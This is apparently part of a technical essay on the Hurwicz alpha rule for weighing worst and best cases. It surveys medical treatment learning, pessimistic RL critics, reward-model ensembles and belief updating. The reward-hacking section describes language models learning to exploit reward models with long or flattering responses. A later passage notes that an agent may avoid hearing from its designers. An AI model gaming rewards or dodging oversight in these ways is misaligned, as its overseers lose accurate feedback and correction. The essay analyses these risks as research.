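A designer who can narrow alpha only to a range will want to know how much the choice affects a learning system's behavior. Researchers have varied the degree of pessimism in several kinds of learning system, but most of the parameters they adjusted weigh the worst case against the average, whereas alpha weighs it against the best case. The fullest test of weighing the worst case against the best comes from medicine.

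### Treatment rules for transplant patients

Saghafian (2023), in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, used alpha-MEU to learn treatment rules from the records of 407 kidney-transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic. These patients take tacrolimus, which keeps the body from rejecting the new organ but can cause diabetes. Every month the doctor chooses a low or a high dose and decides whether to prescribe insulin. The data set has 13 variables per patient for each of 12 months, or 63,492 data points. However, the records covered follow-up visits only in months 1, 4 and 12, and Saghafian interpolated the rest.

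The records can't show what would have happened under other treatments. Doctors may have acted on signs that nobody wrote down, and the tests for blood sugar and drug levels are sometimes wrong. Several causal models can therefore fit the records but predict different results for a new treatment rule. Saghafian estimated one model from the data, built a set of four around it, and scored treatment rules with the Hurwicz formula, using the four causal models in place of the candidate rewards.

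Saghafian tested two learning methods. DAV-Learning values each rule separately under every model and then applies the formula. SAV-Learning applies alpha earlier. It represents a rule's value under each model by a list of 13 numbers, treats each list as an arrow, and mixes the shortest arrow with the longest. The shortest need not come from the least favourable model, so SAV-Learning's alpha is only loosely a weight on the worst case. These are the estimated totals for quality of life, with later months discounted:

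| Alpha | Doctors' actual practice | DAV-Learning | SAV-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.472 | 2.085 | 1.949 |
| 0.25 | 1.468 | 1.939 | 1.888 |
| 0.5 | 1.464 | 1.794 | 1.786 |
| 0.75 | 1.460 | 1.648 | 1.682 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 1.609 | 1.606 |

The gains over actual practice range from 10% to 42% for DAV-Learning and from 10% to 32% for SAV-Learning, and both are largest at an alpha of 0. Each row of the table scores rules at a different alpha, so this pattern doesn't show that optimism is better for patients. At an alpha of 0, a rule's score is the prediction of the model most favorable to it. Under the alpha-MEU formula, increasing alpha can never raise a rule's score, so DAV-Learning's scores would fall as alpha rose, whichever alpha served patients best. The doctors' practice scores almost the same at every alpha, presumably because the models came from records of that practice and their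 predictions differ mainly for rules that nobody has tried.

The scores also look too high. The best health state is worth 0.95 a year, or about 0.079 a month. At the paper's discount factor of 0.95 a month, a patient who stayed in that state forever would score about 1.58. Every learned rule in the table scores more than that, even at an alpha of 1. Unless the calculation differs from its description, overestimates are raising the learned rules' scores. Pessimism cuts DAV-Learning's excess over 1.58 from 0.50 to 0.03.

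A simulation gives a fairer test because its true model stays the same at every alpha. Saghafian simulated 100 patients over 10 visits and gave the learner 10 causal models, all of them wrong. At every alpha, both methods lost less than 0.6% compared with a decision-maker who knows the true model and uses the best rule under it. The loss was lowest at an alpha of about 0.25 and rose toward both ends of the range.

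This result slightly favours mild optimism, but the choice of alpha made little difference, since the loss from even the worst alpha was less than 0.6%. Saghafian drew the parameters of the wrong models at random between 0 and 1 and set the true ones to 0.5, the middle of that range, which may have helped the intermediate alphas. Saghafian declines to draw general conclusions from these experiments.

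The percentage gains in the simulation can also be misleading. SAV-Learning's gain over simulated practice grew from almost nothing at an alpha of 0 to 8% at an alpha of 1, mainly because the score of the simulated practice fell from 1.441 to 1.338. SAV-Learning's own score barely changed (1.442 and 1.444).

In both experiments the uncertainty was about causal models, and all the models shared one set of quality-of-life scores. A patient with diabetes and a low level of tacrolimus scored 0.68 under every model, and a healthy patient with a high level scored 0.95. Candidate rewards would disagree about these scores, so an agent would first need to put the rewards on a common scale. The causal models in the patient study also lay close to a single estimate, while Candidates 1 and 3 value Bold at 100 and 0. A flat loss curve for one set of simulated models is weak evidence about gaps that large.

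One of Saghafian's practical suggestions does carry over. If a questionnaire can only narrow a doctor's alpha to a small interval, the system could show the doctor every rule that is best for some alpha in that interval. In the running example, an interval from 0.6 to 0.8 would give Moderate and Hold back, and a person could choose between them.

### Mixing low and high estimates of future reward

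A deep reinforcement learning agent usually uses a critic, a neural network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Since the agent picks the actions with the highest estimates, it tends to pick actions whose value the critic overestimates. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, softened this remedy in an algorithm called batch-constrained Q-learning. It learns from the value

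λ × (lower estimate) + (1 − λ) × (higher estimate),

where λ is above one half. This is the Hurwicz formula, with λ as alpha and the two critics as the candidates. The critics disagree about how much reward will follow, however, and not about what counts as reward.

The algorithm was designed for an agent that learns from a fixed batch of past experience. An agent that is still exploring can be somewhat optimistic, because if it overrates an unfamiliar action, it tries the action, gets a disappointing result and corrects the estimate. An agent limited to a fixed batch can't try the action, so it never corrects the error.

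Fujimoto and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots with four kinds of data, including a batch of 100,000 steps from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time. It was the only method that matched or beat the policy behind the data in every case. They used the same settings throughout, and the algorithm also restricts the agent to actions resembling those in the batch. The results therefore show that the algorithm works as a whole, but not how much the weighted minimum and maximum contributed.

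With only two critics, mixing the worst estimate with the average is equivalent to mixing it with the best at a different weight, because the average is the midpoint of the two estimates. For estimates of 60 and 100, a weight of λ = 0.75 on the worst and 0.25 on the best gives 70, as does weighting the worst and the average equally. With three or more critics, this equivalence fails because the average also depends on the middle estimates.

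*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) used the average-based version. Its agent adds β times the spread of the two estimates to their average, so a negative β is pessimistic. A β of about −0.71 gives the lower estimate (an alpha of 1), 0 gives the average (an alpha of one half), and about 0.71 gives the higher estimate (an alpha of 0).

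"Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same agent, each trained in 10 runs of a million steps. The optimistic agent earned more reward on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the pessimistic agent earned more on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Because no fixed setting could be best for both, the paper uses a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and gradually favours those that work better, to adjust the degree of optimism, β, during training. The resulting agent outperformed methods with a fixed degree of optimism and set a new record on control tasks that the agent sees only as images.

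Later in 2021, *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* reported that moderate pessimism helped on the simulated Walker and Ant robots, but the bandit failed to find it. A setting that raised the reward in the next episode did not necessarily make the agent learn faster overall, and the bandit gets only one signal per episode. The paper's own method estimates how far off the critics are after every update and adjusts the pessimism accordingly, which made learning more stable.

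Both methods need feedback that an agent with several candidate rewards doesn't have. The robots receive a true reward at every step, so a bad degree of pessimism eventually leads to a low total reward. If an agent tries Bold, and Candidate 1 scores the outcome at 100 while Candidate 3 scores it at 0, the agent can't tell from the outcome which score is right. Optimism about facts can lead an agent to evidence that corrects it, but optimism about what a goal means goes uncorrected unless the designers step in.

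*DROP* (2024) proposes a method for combining optimism and pessimism and cites several others, including one by Nauman and Cygan from 2025. It also notes that pessimism is particularly useful for learning from fixed data, where the problems come from unfamiliar actions.

### Why one overestimate can be enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a result that explains the preference for pessimism. Suppose an agent scores every policy and picks the highest scorer. Its loss, compared with the truly best policy, is at most the sum of two quantities:

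- the best policy's true value minus the highest score that any policy gets;
- the largest amount by which any policy's score exceeds its true value.

In the running example, an agent with an alpha of 0.4 scores Hold back at 40, Moderate at 54 and Bold at 60, so it chooses Bold. If Candidate 3 is right, their true values are 40, 30 and 0. The first quantity is then 40 − 60 = −20, and the second, Bold's overestimate, is 60. Their sum is 40, which is what the agent loses by choosing Bold instead of Hold back.

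Underestimates do no harm as long as at least one good policy gets a fair score, whereas overestimates are harmless only if no policy has a large one. This difference matters most when there are many policies. With only three, pessimism can be the worse mistake. For example, an agent with an alpha of 0.9 chooses Hold back and loses 60 points if Candidate 1 is right. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies, few good ones and too little data about most of them. Some bad policy is then almost certain to get an inflated score, and the agent will choose it.

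Buckman and colleagues' algorithms take the value estimated from the data and subtract a penalty for uncertainty, multiplied by a setting from 0 to 1. The setting mixes the average with the worst case and gives the best case no weight, so a setting of 0 leaves the estimate unchanged. If the best policy's value is uncertain by 5 points and the least-known policy's by 50, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 55 at a setting of 0, 32.5 at 0.5 and 10 at 1. Buckman and colleagues write that the best setting generally lies between the extremes. Their bound can't establish this, because raising the setting never raises the bound, so a case for an intermediate setting has to rest on average performance.

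Their experiments mostly support pessimism. They compared learners on a small grid world, with data sets of up to 200,000 steps, and on simple video games, with 500,000 steps. The learner without a pessimism penalty did well when the data came from varied, exploratory behaviour and badly when they came from a nearly optimal player, who leaves most alternatives untried. Pessimistic learners could imitate the good player and also improve on mediocre ones. On the game Freeway, however, the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, while the learner without a penalty was close to optimal for some mixtures of data.

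Buckman and colleagues point out that the setting couldn't be tuned on the task itself, because an agent confined to a fixed data set can't try out policies to see which setting works.

### Reward hacking and ensembles of reward models

The same problem arises when language models are trained on a learned reward. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The language model may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, such as long or flattering ones. This reward hacking gives developers a strong reason not to be optimistic about uncertain rewards.

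One defence is to train an ensemble, meaning several reward models that learn from the same kind of preference data but can disagree about unfamiliar responses. Ensembles are the closest thing in current practice to a list of candidate rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe three ways of combining the scores, which Coste and colleagues introduced in 2024:

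- mean aggregation takes the average score;
- worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score;
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Coste and colleagues reported that the pessimistic versions reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2024, reached similar conclusions for training and for picking the best of several responses. They added that members of an ensemble can share the same mistakes. If every reward model overrates flattery, no way of combining their scores will reveal it. They also noted that the lowest score can work less well than the average when the ensemble is too small or its members too alike.

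Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift probability towards the low scores but pays a price for moving away from the original distribution. The resulting reward is

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a score and β sets the adversary's price. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the average. As β approaches 0, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule.

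Applied to the running example, with equal weight on the three candidates, the formula gives these scores:

| β | Hold back | Moderate | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 40 | 50 | 53.3 |
| 500 | 40 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 48.7 | 44.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| Close to 0 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

The formula selects Bold when β is above about 216, Moderate when β is between about 11 and 216, and Hold back when β is below about 11. It can therefore produce the same three choices as alpha without using the best case separately. Unlike with the Hurwicz rule, adding copies of a candidate can change the result, except in the limit where β approaches 0, because the formula starts from an average.

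The variance version can score an option below its worst case. At a β of 20, subtracting the variance penalty from Bold's average of 53.3 gives −10, although Bold's value is not below 0 under any candidate. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in an ensemble of 10 models, where eight rate a response highly and two flag it. They still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, where estimates of the finer features of the distribution are unreliable. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

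The paper also proposes a way to avoid tuning β. Developers already penalise a language model for drifting too far from its starting point, and β could be set equal to the strength of that penalty. But the paper acknowledges that the two settings do different jobs and equates them for simplicity, so this is a convenient default that gives no independent reason for a particular degree of pessimism. The paper contains no experiments.

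Reversing the two minus signs gives an optimistic formula that raises the reward when the models disagree. At a β of 100, it gives Bold 61.3, above the average of 53.3. Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic formula from a standard Bayesian argument that does not account for robustness, and use the pessimistic one to prevent reward hacking.

Suppose five reward models score 1,000 equally good responses, and each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. For about one response in 1,000, the highest of the five scores will be at least 35 points above the true value. The corresponding figure is 14 points for the average score and 7 for the lowest. A system that picks the top-ranked response out of 1,000 will therefore pick one with a much larger error if it ranks them by highest score, and searching through more responses makes this worse.

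This is a good argument against an alpha near 0, but it doesn't show that alpha must be 1. Suppose an honest response gets 60 from all five models, while a dishonest one wrongly gets 100 from one model and the same lower score from each of the other four. Averaging gives the mistaken model a weight of one fifth, as does a Hurwicz agent with an alpha of 0.8, so both choose the dishonest response only if the other four models score it above 50. At an alpha of 0.9, those four would have to score it above 55.6, so choosing it would lose less than 4.4 points by their scores. If the scale is unbounded, though, one extreme score could still decide the choice, as Candidate 4's did.

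Treating an unusually high score as an error makes sense when the reward models are imperfect estimates of the same target. It is less clearly right when the models represent different interpretations of a goal, because the one that gives the high score may be the one the designers meant.

Most recent work on reward models takes a pessimistic approach. Dorka (2024) trains a language model on the lower part of a predicted distribution of rewards, and Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group, send cases on which the reward model is uncertain to a stronger language model to judge, instead of lowering the reward.

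*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a system that generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its analysis assumes that the true reward depends on only some features of a response, and that the learned reward gets those features right but also responds to irrelevant ones. The highest-scoring response may therefore rank first because of its irrelevant features. The method subtracts from each score a penalty based on the distance between the outputs of two networks. Like Buckman's method, it lowers a single estimate and gives no weight to a best case. The main theorem requires the penalty's weight to be proportional to the size of the irrelevant part of the learned reward, which a designer would have to estimate.

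### The test that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment that varies alpha over a set of candidate reward functions. The nearest work uses other rules. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) considers agents that know their reward function only within limits. It describes maximin as leading to conservative policies and favours minimax regret. It also discusses a percentile criterion by Delage and Mannor, which can be somewhat less pessimistic than maximin but requires prior information about the rewards.

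D'Adamo applies the Hurwicz rule to learned policies, but the uncertainty is about the effects of a treatment. One version has separate weights for outcomes with and without treatment, so being pessimistic about a treatment's effect means being pessimistic about outcomes with it and optimistic about outcomes without it. With candidate rewards, an agent could similarly be pessimistic about either Bold's total value or its advantage over Hold back.

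A direct test would not be hard to build in CoinRun. An experimenter could give the agent two candidate goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", move the coin, and record the agent's choices at each alpha. But scoring those choices would require deciding which goal is right, so the result would have the same limits as tuning alpha on solved cases.

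## Whether alpha should change as candidates are ruled out

An agent that keeps learning can rule out some of its candidate rewards. In CoinRun, for example, one answer from the designer could rule out "reach the right-hand end." The designer then has to decide whether the agent should keep the same alpha when it chooses again with fewer candidates.

With alpha fixed at 0.6, the running example gives these scores as the list gets shorter:

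| Candidates left | Hold back | Moderate | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 40 | 46 | 40 | Moderate |
| 1 and 3 | 40 | 46 | 40 | Moderate |
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 58 | 76 | Bold |
| 2 and 3 | 40 | 38 | 24 | Hold back |
| 1 only | 40 | 70 | 100 | Bold |
| 2 only | 40 | 50 | 60 | Bold |
| 3 only | 40 | 30 | 0 | Hold back |

Ruling out Candidate 2 changes no score, because the rule uses only each policy's worst and best values. Without Candidate 3, Bold wins at every alpha, since its worst and best values (60 and 100) are higher than Moderate's (50 and 70) and Hold back's 40. Without Candidate 1, Moderate's best value drops from 70 to 50 while its worst stays at 30, so its score falls to 38 and the choice moves from Moderate to Hold back, which scores 40. Once a single candidate remains, each policy has only one value and alpha has no effect.

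Ruling out candidates doesn't always make an agent bolder. Candidate 1, which most favoured taking a chance, had been ruled out. Even if the designer had then lowered alpha to 0.4 because the agent knew more, the agent would still have chosen Moderate, with a value of 42.

### The case for a constant alpha

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2012), in *When is Ambiguity-Attitude Constant?*, argue that alpha is a personal characteristic, while the prior set describes how the chooser sees the world. On this view, evidence should change the prior set but not alpha. Standard theory treats tastes the same way. A test result changes a patient's probabilities, but not how much the patient values a year of life.

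Narrowing the prior set also has much of the effect that changing alpha would have, because the penalty for ambiguity shrinks as a policy's range narrows. With alpha at 0.6, Bold starts with a range of 100 and a penalty of 10. Once Candidate 3 is ruled out, Bold's range is 40 and its penalty is 4. Lowering alpha as well would count the evidence against Candidate 3 twice.

Tying alpha to the length of the list would also bring back the problem of copies. If software had listed 500 versions of Candidate 3, evidence against 499 of them would shorten the list, and so change alpha, without ruling out any reading of the goal.

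A more formal argument also supports keeping alpha fixed. Suppose the designers are about to tell the agent whether Candidate 1 is right. The agent compares a guaranteed value s with a plan that is worth s if Candidate 1 is right and otherwise follows Moderate, worth 50 or 30. The two options differ only if Candidate 1 is wrong, so it seems reasonable that the agent should prefer the plan now exactly when it would prefer Moderate to s after ruling out Candidate 1. Economists call this condition coherency. For any s between 30 and 50, the plan's worst value is 30 and its best is 50, so with an alpha of 0.6 it scores 38, and the agent prefers it when s is below 38. Coherency therefore requires Moderate to score exactly 38 after the exclusion, which means alpha must still be 0.6.

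### Plans that the agent abandons

Coherency covers only comparisons with a guaranteed value. The ranking of two uncertain plans can change after the evidence arrives. Suppose both plans are worth x if Candidate 1 is right. If it is wrong, one plan follows Moderate and the other follows Hold back, so their value profiles are (x, 50, 30) and (x, 40, 40).

| x | Plan with Moderate | Plan with Hold back |
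|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 30 | 38 | 34 |
| 50 | 38 | 44 |
| 100 | 58 | 64 |
| Candidate 1 ruled out | 38 | 40 |

With x at 0, the agent plans to follow Moderate but drops that plan as soon as it learns that Candidate 1 is wrong. With x at 100, it plans to follow Hold back and does so.

This pattern holds for any starting alpha strictly between 0 and 1. If x is lower than every value under the surviving candidates, it is the worst value of both plans, so they differ only in their best values and the agent ranks them as if its alpha among the survivors were 0. If x is higher than every surviving value, it is the best value of both plans, and the agent ranks them as if alpha were 1.

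No single new alpha can fix this, because after the exclusion the agent would need an alpha below 0.5 to carry out the plan it made at x = 0 and an alpha above 0.5 to carry out the plan it made at x = 100. It could remember x and set its alpha based on it, but it would then treat two identical situations differently because of an outcome that can no longer happen.

The change of mind can leave the agent with fewer points under every candidate. With x at 0, it would give up 1 point to commit itself to Moderate, because (−1, 49, 29) scores 19 and the plan with Hold back scores 16. If the designers then rule out Candidate 1, Moderate scores 37 with that point deducted, so the agent would give up a second point to escape the commitment and get a certain 38 from Hold back. It would have had 40 if it had planned on Hold back from the start. If Candidate 1 turns out to be right, the agent has given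 up the first point for nothing.

An agent that foresees its change of mind may prefer not to learn the answer. With x at 0, it would give up almost 4 points to follow Moderate without hearing from the designers, which is an uncomfortable property in a system that relies on asking them. Usually the answer is worth having. In the running example, an agent that learns whether Candidate 1 is right can choose Bold if it is and Hold back if it isn't. That plan is worth (100, 40, 40) and scores 64, while Moderate without the answer scores 46. The problem arises when the agent can gain little by acting on good news.

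The Hurwicz rule can produce a strict reversal only when alpha is above 0 and below 1. At an alpha of 1, a plan's worst value before candidates are ruled out is the lower of x and its worst value among the survivors. A plan that is better among the survivors can therefore tie beforehand but can't lose. The same argument applies to best values at an alpha of 0.

### What evidence does to a set of credences

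The Hurwicz rule responds to evidence only when the evidence rules a candidate out. Suppose a label is nine times as likely under Candidate 1 as under Candidate 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of Candidate 1 against Candidate 3 by nine in every admissible credence, but a set that contained all credences beforehand still contains them all afterwards. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, gives the example of an investor who starts out knowing nothing about a revolutionary drug and, updating this way, learns nothing from the early trials.

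With a narrower prior set, prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to each credence in the set, does respond to such evidence. Suppose the evidence rules out Candidate 1 in the earlier example, where the credence was 0.2 to 0.5 in Candidate 1 and 0.1 to 0.4 in Candidate 3. The credence in Candidate 3 can now be anything from 0.125 to 0.8. Moderate is worth between 34 and 47.5 and Bold between 12 and 52.5, while Hold back is still worth 40. Before the evidence, Hold back was uncontroversially worse than the other two policies. Now an agent with an alpha of 0.6 chooses it, since Moderate scores 39.4 and Bold 28.2.

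Frick and colleagues ask which conditions justify this kind of updating. Their main condition concerns two policies that are assigned the same guaranteed value under the excluded candidates. If the uncontroversial ranking before the evidence favors one of them, meaning it is more secure and has more potential, the agent must choose it once the evidence arrives. Given the usual axioms for the later choices, this condition holds exactly when the agent applies alpha-maxmin to the updated set with some weight. That weight can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever it was before.

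The theorem does not determine alpha because the condition ranks two policies only when one has both the higher floor and the higher ceiling, and every alpha gives the same ranking in those cases. Moderate, which ranges from 34 to 47.5, has a higher ceiling but a lower floor than Hold back, so the condition permits either choice.

Frick and colleagues add a condition that keeps alpha constant. If a policy evaluated before the evidence has the same floor and ceiling as another evaluated after it, the agent must judge both equal to the same guaranteed value. For example, an agent that values a range of 30 to 70 at 46 before the evidence must value that range at 46 afterward. The condition makes clear what constancy means, but a designer who doubts that alpha should stay constant will doubt the condition too.

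#### Agents that agree until the evidence arrives

The effect of keeping alpha constant also depends on the agent's starting alpha. The three agents in the earlier example treated Candidates 2 and 3 as equally likely and made identical choices. Suppose the evidence now rules out Candidate 3, and each agent updates its set but keeps its alpha.

| Alpha | Credence in Candidate 1 before | Credence in Candidate 1 after | Bold's score before | Bold's score after |
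|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 4/5 | 53.3 | 80 |
| 3/4 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 2/7 to 10/11 | 53.3 | 77.7 |
| 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 53.3 | 73.3 |

If the designers now offer a guaranteed 79 in place of Bold, the agent with an alpha of 1 refuses and the other two accept. No choice the agents made before seeing the evidence could have revealed this difference.

The agents agreed at first because the wider sets were expansions of the narrower one, and Bayes' rule doesn't preserve that relation. To keep matching the first agent, the second would need a range of 7/20 to 19/20 after the evidence, but its range is 2/7 to 10/11. No single alpha would restore the match, because the second agent would need an alpha of about 0.66 to value Bold at 80, but about 0.82 to match the first agent on a policy worth 0 under Candidate 1 and 100 under Candidate 2.

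Frick and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't justify prior-by-prior updating for alpha-maxmin, because the result depends on which of several descriptions that fit the same choices is updated. A designer avoids this problem by knowing which description the agent uses. But an agent that infers a person's alpha from their choices can predict what they will choose perfectly until the first piece of news, and wrongly after it.

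#### Three rules for the neo-additive case

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, worked out what three updating rules do to alpha and to δ, the share of credence that a neo-additive agent leaves free. All three rules update the best guess by Bayes' rule. With alpha as the weight on the worst case, and with π for the probability that the best guess gave to the evidence, the results are:

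- Generalised Bayesian updating leaves alpha unchanged and makes the new δ equal to δ / ((1 − δ)π + δ).
- Dempster–Shafer updating raises alpha to 1 and makes the new δ equal to δ × alpha / ((1 − δ)π + δ × alpha).
- Optimistic updating lowers alpha to 0. Its formula for δ is the same as the Dempster–Shafer one, with 1 − alpha in place of alpha.

Suppose the best guess gives each candidate one third, δ is 0.5 and alpha is 0.6, so that Moderate leads Bold by 48 to 46.7. When the evidence rules out Candidate 1, π is two thirds, and the rules give different results:

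| Updating rule | New alpha | New δ | Hold back | Moderate | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayesian | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1 | 0.47 | 40 | 35.3 | 15.8 |
| Optimistic | 0 | 0.375 | 40 | 43.8 | 41.3 |

Under two of the three rules, a single piece of news, however minor, turns a mildly pessimistic agent into a total pessimist or a total optimist. Eichberger and colleagues count this in favour of the third, generalised Bayesian updating, which also follows from applying coherency to bets with two outcomes.

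That rule doesn't preserve alpha for every kind of prior set. Eichberger and colleagues (2012) considered agents with at least four possible states and a prior set defined by lower limits on the probabilities of groups of states. They showed that, under a further technical condition, alpha stays the same after every possible piece of evidence only if the set is neo-additive. A designer who doesn't know what evidence will arrive therefore has a reason to prefer a neo-additive set.

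### What consistency would require

The reversals between plans violate dynamic consistency, which requires that if an agent would prefer one option to another whatever it learned, it also prefers that option beforehand.

Even maximin can fail this test when the prior set is narrow. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red, between 15 and 45 are blue and the rest are green. One bet pays 10 on red or green, and another pays 10 on blue or green. The lowest expected value is 5 for the first bet and 6.67 for the second, so a maximin agent picks the second. The agent then learns whether the ball drawn is green. If it is, both bets pay 10. If it isn't, the lowest expected value is 4 for the first bet and 3.33 for the second, so the agent now prefers the first.

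Their remedy is to enlarge the prior set until it is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every way of combining one credence's probabilities for which information will arrive with other credences' probabilities conditional on that information. Over the enlarged set, the second bet's lowest value drops to 4.44, and the agent picks the first bet from the start. But the enlarged set includes credences in which the chance of red is anything from 0.2 to 0.56, although everyone knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

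A rectangular set isn't enough to make alpha-maxmin dynamically consistent. Beissner, Lin and Riedel show this in *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility* (2017) with a two-step example and an alpha of one half. At each step, the chance of moving up is between 1/4 and 3/4. Option X pays 8 for up then down, 4 for down then up, and nothing otherwise. Option Y pays 4.1 if the first move is up and 2.2 if it is down. X is worth 4 after a first move up and 2 after a first move down, so the agent prefers Y in both cases. Yet before the first move, X scores 3.25 and Y scores 3.15, so the agent prefers X.

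The gap arises for the same reason as the one Kreinovich noticed between applying the rule to two ranges separately and applying it to their product. When the agent evaluates in advance, the worst case combines bad odds at both steps and the best case combines good odds at both. Later, the agent mixes good and bad odds for the second step alone.

Beissner and colleagues restore consistency by applying alpha one step at a time, working backwards from the end. X is then worth 4 or 2 after the first step and 3 before it, so the agent prefers Y throughout. But keeping alpha constant at each step makes the overall alpha vary. X's step-by-step score of 3 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.56 over its full range of 1.25 to 5.25, while Y's score still corresponds to 0.5. In the continuous version of their model, the overall weight on the worst case also varies with time and with the option.

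Working backwards also makes scores depend on the order in which the agent expects to learn things. Suppose it must commit to one policy now and can do nothing with later answers. It knows only that the designers will first say whether one particular candidate is right and then settle the rest. At an alpha of 0.6, the step-by-step scores are:

| What the agent learns first | Hold back | Moderate | Bold |
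|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| Whether Candidate 1 is right | 40 | 50.8 | 54.4 |
| Whether Candidate 3 is right | 40 | 41.2 | 30.4 |

The agent chooses Bold in one case and Moderate in the other two, though the policies and their values are the same in all three. If the agent's designers answer questions in no fixed order, this seems at least as bad as an occasional change of plan.

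An agent avoids both problems if it has precise credences about the coming information. If it gives Candidate 1 a credence of exactly one third and has no view on how to divide the rest, each plan scores x/3 plus two thirds of its Hurwicz score over Candidates 2 and 3. The x/3 is the same for both plans, so the agent prefers Hold back to Moderate before and after the evidence, with the same alpha. Eichberger and colleagues prove a general version for their class of prior sets. When alpha isn't one half and each possible answer leaves at least two states open, an agent that uses generalised Bayesian updating is dynamically consistent exactly when it has precise probabilities for the possible answers. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes a similar structure for minimax regret, in which the consistent version has a unique probability distribution over the signals.

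A designer could use this result if the agent knows which questions it will get answers to. A precise credence in Candidate 1 doesn't prevent reversals when the evidence concerns Candidate 3. The designer would also have to justify the precise credences, which the agent lacked if its candidates fit the evidence equally well.

### Reasons to change alpha anyway

One possible reason to change alpha is surprise. Frick and colleagues suggest that a person's attitude to ambiguity might differ after surprising and unsurprising news, and their theorem allows this. An agent that has just ruled out the candidate it thought most likely seems to have reason to be more cautious.

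If alpha is above one half, generalised Bayesian updating already makes the agent more cautious after a surprise, so raising alpha as well would count the surprise twice. Suppose the best guess gives Candidate 1 a credence of 0.98 and δ is only 0.1. If the evidence then rules out Candidate 1, δ rises to about 0.85, and the agent goes from trusting its guess to behaving almost like a Hurwicz agent. If the guess had given Candidate 1 a credence of only 0.1, δ would have risen to only about 0.11. If alpha is below one half, a larger δ makes uncertain policies look better, so a surprise makes the agent bolder. A designer who had chosen such an alpha would have good reason to raise it after a surprise, but it may be better to avoid an alpha below one half from the start.

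The formula has a serious defect, though, because δ never falls. Ten pieces of unremarkable evidence, each with a probability of one half under the best guess, raise δ from 0.1 to 0.99. For any candidate, the prior set includes credences that predicted exactly this record and tied it to that candidate, so a long record of any kind gives these credences more weight. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* finds that ambiguity also grows with more data under the optimistic and pessimistic rules. An agent that followed any of these rules for long would depend more and more on alpha. Changing alpha to compensate would not correct the cause, which is how the set responds to evidence.

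Hill proposes a rule that widens the set of priors after surprising evidence. The agent holds several nested sets of priors, and the smaller sets represent more precise beliefs held with less confidence. When evidence arrives, the agent discards from each set any prior that gave the evidence too low a probability, applying a stricter threshold to smaller sets. If no prior in a small set survives, the agent falls back on a larger one.

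Suppose the small set contains only the credence (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), with a threshold of 0.05, and the large set contains every credence that gives each candidate at least 0.01, with a threshold of 0.001. When Candidate 1 is ruled out, the agent discards the small set, because the probability of that event under the small set was 0.03, below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian updating would have kept the small set's credence, updated it and chosen Moderate, at 43.3. With the large set and an alpha of 0.6, Moderate scores 38 and the agent chooses Hold back. The surprise has made the agent more cautious without any change in alpha. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and if the small set's threshold had been 0.02, the agent would have kept the small set.

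#### Higher stakes

A fixed alpha gives the same choice if every value in the problem is multiplied by 1,000, but many people would want more caution in the larger problem. Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018) defends the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it can play a role in the decision. A hunch is good enough for a one-dollar bet, but relying on one when many lives are at stake seems irresponsible if the chooser can avoid it. In Hill's model, a high-stakes decision therefore uses a larger set of priors.

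In the running example, this makes the agent more cautious as the stakes rise, with alpha fixed at 0.8. In a minor decision it might use only its best guess of one third for each candidate, and choose Bold. In a more serious one it might use the neo-additive set with δ at 0.5, and choose Moderate, which scores 44. In a grave one it might allow every credence, and choose Hold back. An agent with an alpha below one half would in many cases become less cautious as the stakes rise, because widening a policy's range evenly at both ends raises its score. Hill's main version avoids this problem by applying maximin to the sets.

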